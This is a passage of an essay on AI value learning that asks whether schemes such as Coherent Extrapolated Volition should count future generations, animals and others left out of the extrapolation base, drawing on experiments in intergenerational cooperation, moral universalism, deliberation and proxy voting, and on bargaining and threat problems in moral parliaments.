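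An AI could observe hardly any behavior that shows how much people care about the distant future. Millner's draft cites the economists Christian Gollier and James Hammitt, who point out that markets offer no safe investments lasting more than 20 or 30 years. An AI that used people's choices about the next 30 years to infer their concern for the next 300 would be relying on its own assumptions for most of that period.

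A designer could have the AI ask people what rule they want for everyone, including themselves. But people may sound more generous in a survey than they would be if they had to give something up. The best evidence would come from binding votes on rules that require sacrifices from the voters themselves.

### Five people and a pool

*Cooperating with the future* (Hauser, Rand and colleagues, 2014) describes an experiment in which each group of five people represented a generation. The first group had a pool of 100 units, and each member could take up to 20. If the group took 50 or fewer in total, the pool refilled for the next group; otherwise, every later group got nothing. After each group there was an 80 percent chance of another.

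A purely selfish player takes 20, since later groups cannot reward or punish earlier ones. When players decided individually, 68 percent took no more than their fair share of 10, but this helped later groups very little. Only 4 of the 18 pools that went on to a second generation had been sustained. Two were still full for the third generation, and none for the fourth. In most of the groups that emptied their pool, the greedy players were a minority.

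Hauser and colleagues then had other groups vote. Each player proposed an amount, and everyone received the median of the five proposals. All 20 pools survived in every generation.

Voting helped partly because it reduced the number of cooperators needed to save the pool. If cooperators take exactly 10 and others take 20, the pool survives individual decisions only when all five members cooperate. If 68 percent of people cooperate and groups are formed at random, that happens in about 15 percent of groups. Under median voting, three cooperators are enough, and about 81 percent of groups would have at least that many, so voting would have saved most pools without changing anyone's preferences.

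Voting also seems to have changed some minds, because the share of cooperators rose to 88 percent. Hauser and colleagues think some players care about later groups but don't want to hold back while others take as much as they can. A binding vote reassures them, as in Sen's assurance problem. To test this, they let three players vote and left the other two free to take what they liked, and the pools did much worse. In simulations based on the players' decisions, 84 percent of pools lasted 15 generations under full voting, compared with 1.5 percent under partial voting.

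This is good evidence for Marglin's side. Nobody in a later group had a vote, and the voters had no children there, yet they gave up as much as half of what they could have taken to protect strangers.

The games also show a risk in inferring people's values from their behavior. An AI system that observed only the unregulated games, where pool after pool was depleted, might reasonably have inferred that the players didn't care who came next, whereas from the votes it would have inferred that nearly all of them did.

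However, the experiment made caring about the future fairly easy. Everyone could see what the fair share was, and taking too much was certain to hurt the next group. A player who took only 10 units gave up another 10, while later groups stood to receive about 200 in total if they were equally careful. Someone who valued a later player's unit at a twentieth of their own would have voted to save the pool.

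Hauser and colleagues also made the choice harder in two ways. When they lowered the limit from 50 units to 30, each player had to give up 14 instead of 10, and the researchers estimate that the chance of sustaining a pool fell by about 29 percentage points. When they lowered the chance of another generation from 80 to 60 percent, the expected number of later groups dropped from 4 to 1.5, but the chance of sustaining a pool fell by only about 9 points. The voters apparently paid much more attention to how much they had to give up than to how many people it would help. If living people generally think this way, their concern won't grow much when an AI tells them that a decision will affect a thousand later generations instead of ten.

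## Would better-informed people care enough about those left out?

A defender of CEV can accept all this evidence about how people treat their children, patients and successors, because under CEV the AI is supposed to work out what people would want if they weren't making mistakes. Voters in an experiment who pay little attention to how many future people they could help may be making such a mistake.

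Arbital uses this idea to defend leaving mammals out of the extrapolation base, and the same defense could cover anyone else who is left out. The argument is that if outsiders ought to count, idealized people will realize it and the AI will act on it, so leaving outsiders out does them no harm. If idealized people still wouldn't want outsiders to count, then "it wasn't right" to count them, and leaving them out avoids a mistake that might be permanent.

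In the town choosing between a clinic and a road, the first case might mean that A and B, after thinking it over, care about everyone as much as themselves. A's concern for E would rise from 0.8 to 1, and B's from 0 to 1. A, B and E would each have a weight of 2, so E would do as well as if E had been on the list.

This is a serious argument because every designer presumably has some false moral beliefs, and a process that might find them is better than one that can't. Following the idealized preferences of voters in 1800 would probably have done more for slaves than following the voters' actual opinions.

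### What "right" means

The second half of the defense depends on "right" meaning what idealized people would choose. Otherwise, their refusal to count E would not show that the refusal was right.

According to Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, someone who asks what is right is asking what our present way of making decisions would lead to if we extended it, for example by knowing more. Arbital adds that this fixes the standard for each speaker, so murder would still be wrong even if a drug later made everyone want to commit it.

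On this view, your idealized self would by definition see what is right, as you mean the word. But the definition doesn't make E any safer, because whether A and B would want to count E after enough thought depends on what A and B are like. If they wouldn't, E goes without the clinic, and by definition A and B can't correctly call this wrong.

Many people believe instead that a group could be fully informed, calm and consistent, and still be wrong to ignore somebody's pain. They could still use CEV as a method for finding out what is right. A LessWrong post co-written by crazy88 treats CEV this way, as an epistemic proposal rather than a metaphysical one. Arbital compares CEV to a method that two physicists could agree on while disagreeing about the mass of the electron. But an electron has a mass whether or not anyone measures it, and a good method can give the wrong figure. If CEV is like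 that, then even if the idealized A and B refuse to count E, their refusal is only evidence that E shouldn't count. It may be weak evidence, since A and B are the ones who would lose the road.

Even if Arbital is correct about what "right" means, people's idealized selves may disagree, as Arbital accepts. It describes a case in which 90 percent of idealized humanity would happily own artificial slaves, and says that their verdict would not be "ideally righter" from the sponsors' point of view. So a majority's refusal to count outsiders wouldn't show that counting them was wrong by everyone's standard. If A's idealized self would want to count E and B's wouldn't, the AI might still leave E out, even though counting E would be right as A uses the word.

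### A chief executive and a world of men

Moret (2023), in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, tests Arbital's defense against two imaginary proposals. One would idealize only the preferences of the chief executive of the company that first builds a superintelligent AI, and the other only those of men. The defense applies equally well to both. By that reasoning, if women ought to count, men who knew more and had thought longer would realize it, and if they didn't, counting women would have been a mistake.

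Hardly anyone would accept either proposal. Moret grants that the chief executive, or men in general, might come to care about everyone equally after enough thought. But they might not, and then the people left out would suffer.

This doesn't depend on men being especially selfish. Suppose a woman could be 95 percent sure that idealized men would give her full weight. She would still be taking a 5 percent risk of having less weight, or none. In return, she would only be protected against the error of counting women if they don't matter, and she can be quite sure that they do.

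Moret is mainly concerned with animals and possible digital minds, but the argument works at least as well for people who haven't been born.

A defender might answer that women and the company's employees can object, while animals and future people cannot. This is a good reason to expect trouble from a plan that counts only men. But the plan would be no fairer if the company launched it secretly, so that no woman could object in time. Moret also points out that our sense of whom it is unfair to ignore has changed. People deciding whom to include many years ago might have left out many powerless humans without feeling like jerks.

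Arbital concedes that the project's builders could use the error-correction argument to count only themselves, and it relies on fairness and the need for agreement to rule this out. The error-correction argument therefore seems to do little to settle who should be counted, because it supports any boundary, including one drawn around a single person. A designer who rejects the chief executive's plan because it is unfair to everyone else needs to explain why fairness doesn't also require counting E.

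The defender could say that idealized humanity is more trustworthy than one executive. This may be true when those left out are other living humans, since eight billion people will include somebody who cares about almost anyone. Moret doubts that it helps animals, and asks us to imagine that men had always treated women as factory farms treat animals. We would then trust a plan that idealized only men even less than we do now. How people have treated a group is some evidence of how they would treat it after reflection. By that test, many conquered peoples would also have had reason to worry.

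Moret also argues that if idealized people would give outsiders full weight anyway, adding the outsiders should change very little, so anyone who thinks it important to keep them out must expect their inclusion to make a difference. A defender of excluding them can reply that idealized people would protect a wolf's welfare without adopting its wishes, so including its wishes would change the result even if everybody cared about wolves. This reply seems reasonable for wolves but is less convincing for someone born in 2100, because caring about a person includes caring what they want.

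### How widely people care now

The danger of relying on idealized people depends on how likely they are to care too little about those left out. Nobody can survey them, but researchers have measured how much actual people care now, which is where idealization would start.

Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden (2025), in *Universalism*, surveyed nearly 64,000 people in 60 countries, which together have 85 percent of the world's population. Each person imagined dividing the local equivalent of $1,000 between two other people with the same standard of living. Some questions paired a stranger from the respondent's own country with someone closer, such as a relative, a friend or a person of the same religion. Another paired someone from their own country with someone from anywhere in the world.

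On average, people gave the closer person 63.4 percent of the money. In a simple model where money matters less to people the more they have, this implies that they care roughly 58 percent as much about the more distant person as about the closer one. About 27 percent of respondents divided the money equally overall, and 6 percent always gave all of it to the closer person.

Men gave the more distant person about two percentage points less than women did, and richer people gave slightly less than poorer ones. Moret's two imaginary proposals would therefore start from a narrower concern for others than the human average, though the differences are small and the argument doesn't depend on them.

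These figures measure how people divide their concern among others, but not how much concern they have. Someone who gives a friend and a stranger a weight of 0.01 each will split the money equally between them, and so will someone who gives each a weight of 0.9. An uncounted stranger would get 90 times as much weight from the second person as from the first.

The way researchers ask the question may also make people look more partial than they are. *How to properly measure moral universalism*, by Boyer-Kassem and Duchene, criticizes an earlier American version of the question for this reason. An American who gives more money to a compatriot than to a foreigner may be trying to benefit both equally, perhaps because money buys more abroad. This could explain part of the preference for compatriots, but not why people favor a friend over a stranger from the same country.

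The timing of the interviews, between September 2020 and February 2021, may also have mattered. *Do Crises Increase Parochial Behavior?* (2026) finds, based on donations, that people became more parochial during the Covid pandemic. Experience of democracy seems to have the opposite effect. Cappelen and colleagues compared age groups across countries, and migrants from different countries living in the same country. In both comparisons, people with more experience of democracy were more generous to strangers.

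How widely people care depends partly on the lives they have led. CEV models people growing up together, so the AI would have to imagine a society for them to grow up in. If it chose a fearful society, they might end up caring less about outsiders than they do now.

Idealization may need to raise people's concern for future generations more than for most other groups. *Future Generations Hold the Lowest Moral Standing*, published in April 2026, reports 15 studies in which people consistently showed less moral concern for future generations than for groups alive today, including marginalized ones. Some non-human groups also ranked above future generations.

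### What happens when people think about it

As a small test of reflection, Cappelen and colleagues asked half of their respondents how they would divide the money if they did what they thought was morally right. This lowered the closer person's share by only 0.6 percentage points. Telling some of these people to assume that both recipients were equally good made no significant further difference.

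If favoritism were mostly a lapse, asking about morality should have reduced it more, though a few extra words in a telephone interview don't give people much to reflect on. Many people seem to think they owe more to those close to them. That belief may not rest on any factual error, so idealization may not change it the way it can correct Fred's belief about which box holds the diamond.

Lindauer, Mayorga and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing the effect of rational and emotional appeals on donation behavior*, gave people an argument based on the philosopher Peter Singer's example of a child drowning in a shallow pond. Almost everyone agrees that we should save the child, and the argument was that faraway children matter just as much. People also read that we may feel less for those children because our ancestors lived in small groups that distrusted outsiders. This is close to what CEV is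 supposed to do, because it gives people both a new argument and an unflattering explanation of their own feelings.

Each of the 975 Americans in the final sample had a chance of winning $100 and said how much of it they would give to a charity for poor children abroad.

| What people saw first | Average pledge |
|---|---|
| Nothing | $35.66 |
| The argument | $41.83 |
| A picture and story of one child who had received help | $45.51 |

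The argument raised pledges by about 17 percent, although the statistical evidence was fairly weak. The difference between the argument's effect and the picture's could easily be chance. People who read the argument didn't report a significantly stronger sense of moral responsibility than people who saw nothing, so it may have changed their giving more than their sense of obligation. Lindauer and colleagues didn't test whether the effect lasted. *Altruistic Behavior in Charitable Giving* describes the wider evidence on rational appeals as inconclusive, because some work better than others.

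*Cultivating Multigenerational Moral Expansion* (Law, Young and Syropoulos, 2025) reports three studies with 8,775 participants. Some participants played the leader of a committee that protects future generations, and some did a philosophical exercise about reducing harm to later generations. Both activities increased participants' concern for future people. When participants had only a fixed amount of concern to distribute, they gave more to future people by giving less to members of their own groups.

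People who were prompted to think about future generations cared more about them, which is encouraging for the defense of CEV. But the committee leader's job was to speak for future people, so the role-play looks more like a test of proxy representation. An AI that only idealized people's existing wishes might never give anyone that job.

Talking with others can also make people more generous, though perhaps mainly to those in the conversation. In *How group deliberation shapes distributional preferences*, Ferreira, Schokkaert and Tarroux (2026) describe an experiment in Lyon that randomly assigned the members of five-person groups to positions from rich to poor. Each member ranked seven ways of dividing money among the group, all of which gave the middle member €11. The least equal gave the richest member €26.50 and the poorest €1.50, out of €60 in total. The most equal gave everyone €11,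 or €55 in total.

The groups then chatted in writing for ten minutes, and everyone ranked the options again in private. They ranked them a third time after joining new groups that they hadn't talked to. The table gives average scores, where 0 means always preferring the less equal option and 1 means always preferring the more equal one.

| | Before talking | After talking | With a new group |
|---|---|---|---|
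| Two richest members | 0.08 | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| Middle member | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.85 |

The rich members became much more generous to the people they had talked to, then mostly went back to their old preferences when the money would go to strangers. Ferreira and colleagues think most of this change came from feeling attached to the group. The middle members kept their new preferences, which suggests that arguments or other people's examples had changed their minds. Other participants saw their group's choices but spent the ten minutes writing an essay alone. The rich members among them hardly changed their preferences.

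CEV would give everyone in the base something like a very long conversation with everyone else in it. If that mostly strengthens their attachment to one another, it could widen the gap between people in the base and people outside it. The middle members are a more hopeful example, but they gave up nothing for equality. A and B are more like the rich members, because they have to give up the road for E to get the clinic.

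Growing up may not widen concern either. *When development constricts our moral circle* (Marshall, Wilks and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies in which younger children cared more widely than older children and adults. In the United States and Germany, younger children thought that parents, friends and strangers all had a duty to help a child who was hungry or had fallen, while older children thought that only parents did. In one American study, children usually chose to save two dogs over one person, while adults chose to save one person even over 100 dogs.

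The pattern isn't universal. In Uganda, older children were more likely than younger ones to say that friends and strangers should help. These studies are also only about what children think people ought to do. Other research finds that older children are more willing to give strangers things they value, such as stickers. One explanation Marshall and colleagues suggest for the pattern is that older children better understand that helping one person can mean not helping another. If so, knowing more can sometimes narrow people's sense of whom they have to help.

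None of these experiments comes close to idealization, in which people would hear every argument and learn everything the AI knows. Ten minutes of chat is a poor guide to what they would think then. Someone who expects idealized people to be impartial can treat the extra $6 in pledges as a first step, and a skeptic can point to the 0.6 percentage points, but we can't infer from either figure where further thought would lead.

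But the experiments give some reason to doubt that more thought always moves people in the same direction. A picture, an argument, a chat and an essay written alone had different effects, so the result of idealization may depend on which of these the AI imagines and for how long. A designer who chooses the procedure may be partly choosing how much E counts. The evidence therefore can't show that idealized people would neglect E, but it doesn't justify assuming that they wouldn't.

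### Which mistake is worse?

A designer who leaves a group out risks ignoring people who ought to count. A designer who includes it risks giving influence to a group that shouldn't have any. Suppose these mistakes are equally bad and neither can be undone. Let q be the chance that the group ought to count, and r the chance that idealized people would fail to see this. Leaving the group out is then the safer choice only if

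q × r < 1 − q

| Chance that the group ought to count | Leave it out only if the chance that idealized people miss this is below |
|---|---|
| 50% | 100% |
| 90% | 11% |
| 99% | 1% |

The error-correction argument is therefore strongest when a designer doesn't know whether a group matters, as may be true of krill. Hardly anyone doubts that a child born next year will matter. To leave that child out for this reason, a designer would need to be about 99 percent sure that idealized people would correct the omission, and the evidence doesn't support that much confidence.

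Moret thinks neglecting beings that can suffer is a far worse mistake than including things that can't, because it could allow suffering on an enormous scale. Moret would include anything with a non-negligible chance of being sentient, meaning able to have good or bad experiences. This may go too far, because if the AI attributed wishes to billions of things that felt nothing, beings that do feel would lose influence.

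Including a group also isn't clearly harder to undo than leaving it out. CEV's first round can change who counts in the next, so if a designer wrongly added a hundred million members to a base of eight billion, the others could remove them, though they might not be able to remove trillions of future people or krill. That is a reason to worry about how much influence newcomers get, but it doesn't follow that they should have none. If a designer wrongly leaves a group out and the idealized people who were included don't mind, nobody in the group has a vote to reopen the question.

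Even if idealized people wanted to include outsiders, living people might prevent it. In an Arbital thought experiment, ancient Greeks build a CEV, look at the result before running it, and are horrified to find no glorious deaths in battle. A person today with the power to stop the process might be just as horrified to learn that our idealized selves wanted to share the world equally with strangers. An off switch that protects living people from a bad result could therefore also keep outsiders from being included.

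Including outsiders has other dangers. Arbital raises concerns about what animals would want, and Moret accepts that predators might have violent wishes. But the possible victims would have wishes too, and Moret expects their desire to avoid terrible suffering to outweigh the predators' wishes. If the base includes only humans, the victims' wishes count only to the extent that humans care about them.

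Moret takes some practical risks more seriously. An AI designed to value digital minds might create many of them and fail to notice that they were suffering. An error that reversed its goal could be worse, because the AI would work against the wishes of every being it was meant to serve. People who strongly preferred ordinary CEV might also fight a plan to include everyone, and the backlash could leave animals and digital minds worse off than if nobody had tried. Moret therefore leaves open whether anyone should attempt such a plan in practice.

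## Who pays when protection has to be bargained for?

Arbital's third argument for leaving mammals out of CEV doesn't depend on what idealized people would conclude. People disagree about how much animals matter. To avoid a fight over who rules the world, the AI would give every living person an equal share of influence, and anyone who cares about animals could use part of their share to protect them.

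The same argument applies to E, or to a child born next year. Whatever E gets comes out of A's share, as it did when each person had one unit of influence.

### A parliament of delegates

The philosopher Nick Bostrom first suggested the method for a single person who isn't sure which moral theory is right. Newberry and Ord develop it in more detail in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2021). Each theory gets delegates in an imaginary parliament, in proportion to how likely the person thinks the theory is to be right. The delegates bargain and then vote.

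In Newberry and Ord's example, Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She has 40 percent confidence in a theory on which only human welfare matters, 30 percent in one that also counts vertebrates such as pigs, 10 percent in one that counts all animals, and 20 percent in a rule against eating pork. If she followed her favorite theory, she would order the pie. Newberry and Ord think her parliament would probably choose the curry, since no delegate strongly objects to it. The clams have no delegates of their own and are spared because a tenth of the parliament cares about them and bargains hard.

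Small groups can bargain because the delegates believe that a lottery will pick the winner, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes. Ten percent of the votes then gives an option a 10 percent chance of winning, so the other delegates have a reason to offer something for those votes. The option with the most votes actually wins, but the delegates don't know that. If they did, 51 percent of them could ignore everyone else.

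Arbital suggests using this parliament in CEV, with people's idealized wishes in place of moral theories. Suppose A and B have equal numbers of delegates, and the town must choose between a library and a pool, and between a clinic and a road. A wants the clinic for E's sake and would also like the library. B mildly prefers the road but badly wants the pool. A's delegates can offer to vote for the pool if B's delegates vote for the clinic. If B's delegates accept, E gets the clinic and A gives up the library.

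Arbital predicts that such deals would protect animals well. Most people would gain little from hurting animals in a world with a superintelligent AI, so a small group that strongly objected should be able to stop it. *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, makes a similar point about digital minds. If treating them well is cheap, the few people who care can pay everyone else to do it.

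This is the best case for bargaining, and it may cover many situations, but it depends on how much A has to offer. If E needs land that B also wants, A has to offer much more. A carer who has already used their influence on one person also has less left for the next.

### Dividing the world between three people

Suppose A and B each control half of the world's resources, and E controls none. B cares only about B's own share. A cares about E too, and A's utility is

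U_A = 0.7 ln(a) + 0.3 ln(e)

where a is what A keeps and e is what E ends up with. The logarithms mean that doubling someone's share is worth the same however large the share is, so a given amount matters more to a person who has little. A does best by dividing A's half in the ratio 7 to 3, which leaves A with 0.35 and E with 0.15. B keeps 0.50.

E gets the least, and A pays for all of it. B has the most because B has never cared about anyone else.

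Now suppose that each of the three controls a third. A would give to E only if E had less than three sevenths of what A has. E already has as much as A, so A gives nothing and each keeps a third.

| | A | E | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B each control half | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| Each of the three controls a third | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Counting E reduces B's share by about 0.17 and A's by less than 0.02. A still prefers the second row, because A's utility rises from −1.30 to −1.10. A would vote to give E standing, and B would vote against it.

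The second row also shows that counting E and letting A care about E need not count E twice. Suppose the AI gave E standing but divided resources to maximize the sum of everyone's total utilities. E would have a weight of 1 from E's own claim and 0.3 from A's concern, so E would get 0.43, A 0.23 and B 0.33. A never wanted to give E that much. (If the AI scaled A's utility so that A's own share had a weight of 1, B would lose too, and A and B would get 0.29 each.) This is the double counting that Dworkin objected to, and it comes from adding utilities. When shares are fixed and A cares about what E ends up with, A gives E nothing more once E has enough.

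The condition about what A cares about matters. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) suggests that people today tend to spend a fixed fraction of their resources on causes they share with others, however much good the money does. If A gave E 30 percent of whatever A had, E would again end up with 0.43. But A would have chosen to give the extra, and B would still have a third.

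A designer might compromise by giving E a small share, say a tenth, taken equally from A and B. This helps E very little. A cuts its gift from 0.15 to 0.065, so E ends up with 0.165 instead of 0.15, while A keeps 0.385 instead of 0.35. *Pareto optimal redistribution and private charity* (Warr, 1982) describes the same effect in taxation. When a government moves a dollar from donors to the people they support, the donors give a dollar less, until they are giving nothing. In this example, A stops giving once E's own share exceeds about 0.18, and E receives the full benefit only of increases beyond that point.

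### When several people care about E

Having more carers may not help E as much as one would expect. If each of them cares only about what E ends up with, each can leave it to the others to make the concessions that protect E.

Suppose that everyone with standing cares about E exactly as A does, and that they control equal shares of the world's resources. Each person stops giving once E has three sevenths as much as that person keeps, no matter who provided it. The table shows what fraction of the world's resources E gets if they all decide separately and if they can make a binding agreement.

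| People with standing, all of whom care about E | E's share if they decide separately | E's share if they agree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.041 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 0.0043 | 0.30 |

If E is one person, the agreement is far too generous, since with 100 carers E would have over 40 times as much as any of them. But if E stands for everyone not yet born, 0.0043 is a terrible result, even though everyone in the population cares.

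When carers differ from one another, many give nothing. *Privately provided public goods in a large economy* (Andreoni, 1988) examines a model in which the fraction of people who contribute falls towards zero as the economy grows. Andreoni took this as evidence against the model, because real charity doesn't follow this pattern. People must also give for reasons other than concern for the result. This is encouraging for E if the AI follows people's actual behavior. It is less encouraging under CEV, which might remove some of those other reasons, such as wanting to look generous, when it idealizes people.

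Carers could promise to pay only if the others do. Forethought is pessimistic about such contracts. A contract that everyone has to sign fails if one person refuses, while one that needs only 90 percent lets each person hope to be among the 10 percent who don't pay. Someone who expected the contract might also change their own values so that they no longer cared and wouldn't be asked to pay.

An AI that could read everyone's wishes and enforce their agreements might avoid most of this. Forethought concedes that a contract that everyone had to sign could work among perfectly rational people whose preferences were easy to read. But anyone who could stop caring about others before the AI read their preferences would still have an incentive to do so.

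Forethought's preferred remedy is a government that can tax people for things they vote for. Christiano (2020), in *Moral public goods*, gives the example of nobles who care very little about the poor. It may still be in their interest to tax themselves heavily, for the same reason people in Sen's isolation paradox would vote for a law requiring everyone to save. A tax would also make B pay part of the cost of helping E, but the voters, who don't include E, have to want it.

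### Threats

The imaginary lottery protects minorities by giving any group with votes, including a minority that wants to hurt people, some power over the expected result.

Cederborg (2023), in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, imagines a few fanatics who regard everyone else as heretics and want the AI to punish them as severely as possible. The fanatics' delegates will vote for the worst punishment the AI can devise unless the heretics' delegates offer them something they like better. All the delegates believe the lottery is real, so the heretics' delegates think the fanatics have a real chance of winning and may agree to a lesser punishment to avoid the worst one.

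In a note added to Arbital in 2023, Yudkowsky accepted the objection and illustrated it with numbers. Suppose the fanatics are 1 percent of the population. A good future is worth 1 to each of the others, and the future the fanatics want is worth −100. Without a deal, the others expect 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100), or −0.01. They would do better with a deal that gave the fanatics the entire future and left the others with nothing, which is worth 0. If the fanatics' future were worth −1,000 to the others, they would expect −9.01 and would accept considerable suffering to avoid that outcome.

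Yudkowsky agreed that this was reason enough not to start from such a lottery. He added that people who couldn't reliably spot the problem, perhaps including himself, weren't reliably smart enough to implement CEV. Cederborg says nobody noticed the problem for over a decade.

Bostrom wanted to forbid delegates from blackmailing each other, though he admitted, in a comment reproduced in *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, that he had not fully specified the rule. Such a ban wouldn't stop Cederborg's fanatics, who vote for the punishment because they want it, not as a threat to gain something else.

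Simply dropping the lottery would let any majority do whatever it liked to everyone else. A designer could instead change what happens when the delegates fail to agree. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) discusses several such fallbacks for bargaining between moral theories, including doing nothing. If the AI did nothing, the fanatics would have no chance of winning a lottery, and the heretics could refuse to negotiate. But Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also point out that whoever gains least from an agreement has the strongest position. That favours B, who is already comfortable and can wait, over A, who wants a clinic for somebody who is ill.

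People without a share are in a worse position than the heretics, who can at least bargain. In one of Cederborg's examples of a "lesser" punishment, the AI creates a quadrillion minds for each heretic, designed so that this particular heretic will care about them as much as possible. It then torments the minds, which have no vote, because the heretic, who does have one, cares about them.

People who aren't fanatics can make threats too. *Convergence and Compromise* describes a simple case in which Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, so Alice threatens to mistreat animals unless Bob gives her some of his resources. B could threaten A in the same way. If B could destroy two thirds of whatever A sets aside for E, A would give up as much as 0.14 of the world's resources to prevent this, and would divide what remained between A and E in the usual way.

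| | A | E | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the threat | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| After A pays the most A would be willing to pay | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.64 |

E loses more than a quarter of what E had, even though B never carries out the threat. If A cared more about E, B could demand more. If nobody cared about E, B would gain nothing by threatening E, but E would also have nothing.

Cederborg's suggested fix is to ignore any preference about a person unless it is concern for that person's well-being or the person would approve of counting it. The fanatics could then no longer use their hatred of the heretics in the negotiation. The rule might not stop B, who has no feelings about E and only wants A's resources, so the parliament would also need a ban on blackmail. Cederborg applies the rule to the people the AI already counts, and E isn't one of them, so the rule as written doesn't prevent the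 AI from acting on somebody's wish to hurt E.

### A taste or a debt?

If you want animals protected and most people don't, Arbital says it seems reasonable that you "should justly need to expend some negotiating strength" to protect them. It argues that the programmers have no particular reason to listen to you rather than to Alice, who doesn't care about animals.

That would be right if protecting E were a taste. *Convergence and Compromise* gives the example of a multimillionaire who wants to own every Roman coin with a portrait of Julius Caesar. He has to buy the coins from their owners, and nobody would think non-collectors should contribute. If some of the coins stay in museums, he is disappointed, but neither he nor the coins have been wronged.

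A might say that E is different because E can be wronged, so B owes E something whether or not B cares. Arbital's programmers have a decent reply, which is that plenty of people believe everyone owes something to their cause. The fanatics, who believe that heretics deserve to suffer, would call that a debt too. A programmer who made everybody give something up for A's convictions would need a reason not to do the same for the fanatics' convictions.

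There is a reason to treat E's claim differently from the fanatics', since E's claim is to be protected and theirs is to hurt someone else. But this is a moral judgment, and programmers who make it are no longer neutral between A and B. They weren't neutral before either, because by giving A and B half of the world each, they had already decided that E was owed nothing.

Arbital makes the same judgment in its "selfish bastards" case, where the majority wants artificial slaves so badly that the minority who object can't offer enough to stop them. Arbital treats this as unfair to the slaves, not as the result of a fair negotiation, and asks, "what about being fair to the artificial people who are being hurt?" But if it is unfair to enslave these people when nobody can offer enough to prevent it, it must also be unfair to make the minority bargain for the artificial people's freedom when a small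 concession would secure it.

Economists have defended ordinary redistribution in a way that resembles Arbital's approach. Hochman and Rodgers, in *Optimal Redistribution*, explained it by people's concern for one another, and *The Hardest of All the Problems*, a history of their theory, describes how this provided an efficiency case for redistribution. The argument is useful for persuading rich people who already care about the poor, but if they stopped caring, the efficiency case would disappear even though the poor would need the money just as much.

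Most countries don't treat protecting children as a matter of personal preference. People without children pay taxes for schools, and parents don't have to give up their say in road policy to stop a neighbor from assaulting their child. Some taxpayers resent paying for schools, but few would say that only people who are fond of children should pay.

If E is owed a third, the bargain also puts the burden on the wrong person. When A and B control half each, B ends up with 0.17 more than a third and A with only 0.02 more. B holds nearly everything E is missing, but A bears the burden of protecting E.

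Like the error-correction argument, the fairness argument is more convincing for krill than for a child born next year. Where people reasonably disagree about whether a creature has any claims, it may be right for those who think it does to use their own influence to protect it until they can persuade the rest. But B would accept the child's claims without argument once the child was born.

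## How could people left out be counted in their own right?

If a child born next year has claims of her own, an AI has to give her some weight, and somebody has to say what she would want. She can't choose that person or correct what they say. People who design elections have worked on this problem for more than a century, mostly for living children.

### Votes for children

The demographer Paul Demeny proposed that parents vote on their children's behalf until the children come of age, a system now called Demeny voting. In the town choosing between a clinic and a road, A and B tied in an ordinary vote. If E were A's young child, A would cast a second vote for the clinic on E's behalf, and the clinic would win two to one.

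The idea is older than Demeny. Van Parijs, in *The Disfranchisement of the Elderly, and Other Attempts to Secure Intergenerational Justice*, traces it to Henri Lasserre, who proposed in 1873 giving every French citizen a vote, with fathers casting the votes of their wives and children. In 1923 the French parliament agreed, by 440 to 135, to consider votes for children together with votes for women. The government stalled, and eventually French women got the vote but children did not. The only actual scheme Van Parijs found was in French-ruled Tunisia and Morocco between the world wars, where fathers of four or more children had a second vote.

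Supporters disagree about which parent should cast the vote. The sociologist Stein Ringen would choose the mother, because his research on family budgets suggests that mothers care more about children's interests than fathers do. A French campaign in 1930 proposed giving fathers the votes of their first, third and fifth children and mothers the rest, so that fathers would never have fewer votes than mothers. Van Parijs would reverse this order, giving the first child's vote to the mother.

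They also disagree about whose vote it is. RIETI's *What is an Ideal Election System?* describes it as the child's own vote, which a parent casts because the child can't. Van Parijs thinks that giving some adults more votes than others can't be just in itself, since some people can't have children and others have lost them. He would defend the scheme only by its results. If the vote is the child's, a parent who uses it selfishly has misused something that belongs to the child, though nobody can find this out when the ballot is secret.

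### Do proxies vote for the people they represent?

Kamijo, Hizen and Saijo reported the first experiment on Demeny voting in *Hearing the voice of future generations* (2015). *Voting on Behalf of a Future Generation* (2019) describes a later version with 321 Japanese students in groups of three. Two members of each group voted either to give everyone 500 yen or to take 600 each and leave 300 for the third member, who represented the future and had no vote.

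With one vote each, 35 to 37 percent of students chose the equal division. Some students then considered how they would cast a second vote on behalf of the future, and about 70 percent of these proxy votes went to the equal division. This is a higher share than among the students' own votes, but about 30 percent of the proxy votes still went against the person they were meant to represent.

A proxy vote can also affect how the people who don't get one vote. When the researchers gave one voter a second vote without explaining why, only 30 percent of the voters with a single vote chose the equal division, compared with 38 percent when they explained that the extra vote was for the future. People may become less generous if they think someone else has simply received more power.

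If everyone who chose the equal division for themselves also chose it as a proxy, then on these figures it would win about 46 percent of the time with an explained proxy vote, up from 37 percent under ordinary voting. The person without a vote would still usually lose.

Most of these students were not parents. *Proxy Voting for Future Generations* (2023) repeated the experiment with 54 visitors to a university festival and gave the proxy votes to parents first. The share of votes for options that treated the future person at least equally rose only from 47 to 52 percent, which could easily be due to chance. Five of the 18 proxies voted for the option that favored themselves, and all five had also chosen it with their own vote. After allowing for age, parents were less likely than other people to favor the future person, though the sample was very small. The option that favored the voters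 also paid the most in total, so some people may have chosen it for that reason.

The most discouraging result comes from an online experiment in which 2,000 parents voted on how much they would all donate to organizations working for future generations. Letting parents of children under voting age propose a second amount on their children's behalf lowered the donation. Kamijo (2024), in *Theoretical and experimental research on voting systems to correct the distortions*, reports that mothers were especially generous when they had only one vote, but less so when they also had a proxy vote. Perhaps a mother with one vote uses it for the whole family, and feels freer to use it for herself once her child has a vote too. Kamijo also describes a more hopeful experiment on economic policy, where proxy voting didn't change which policies people wanted but led them to take a longer view of when to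 achieve the goals.

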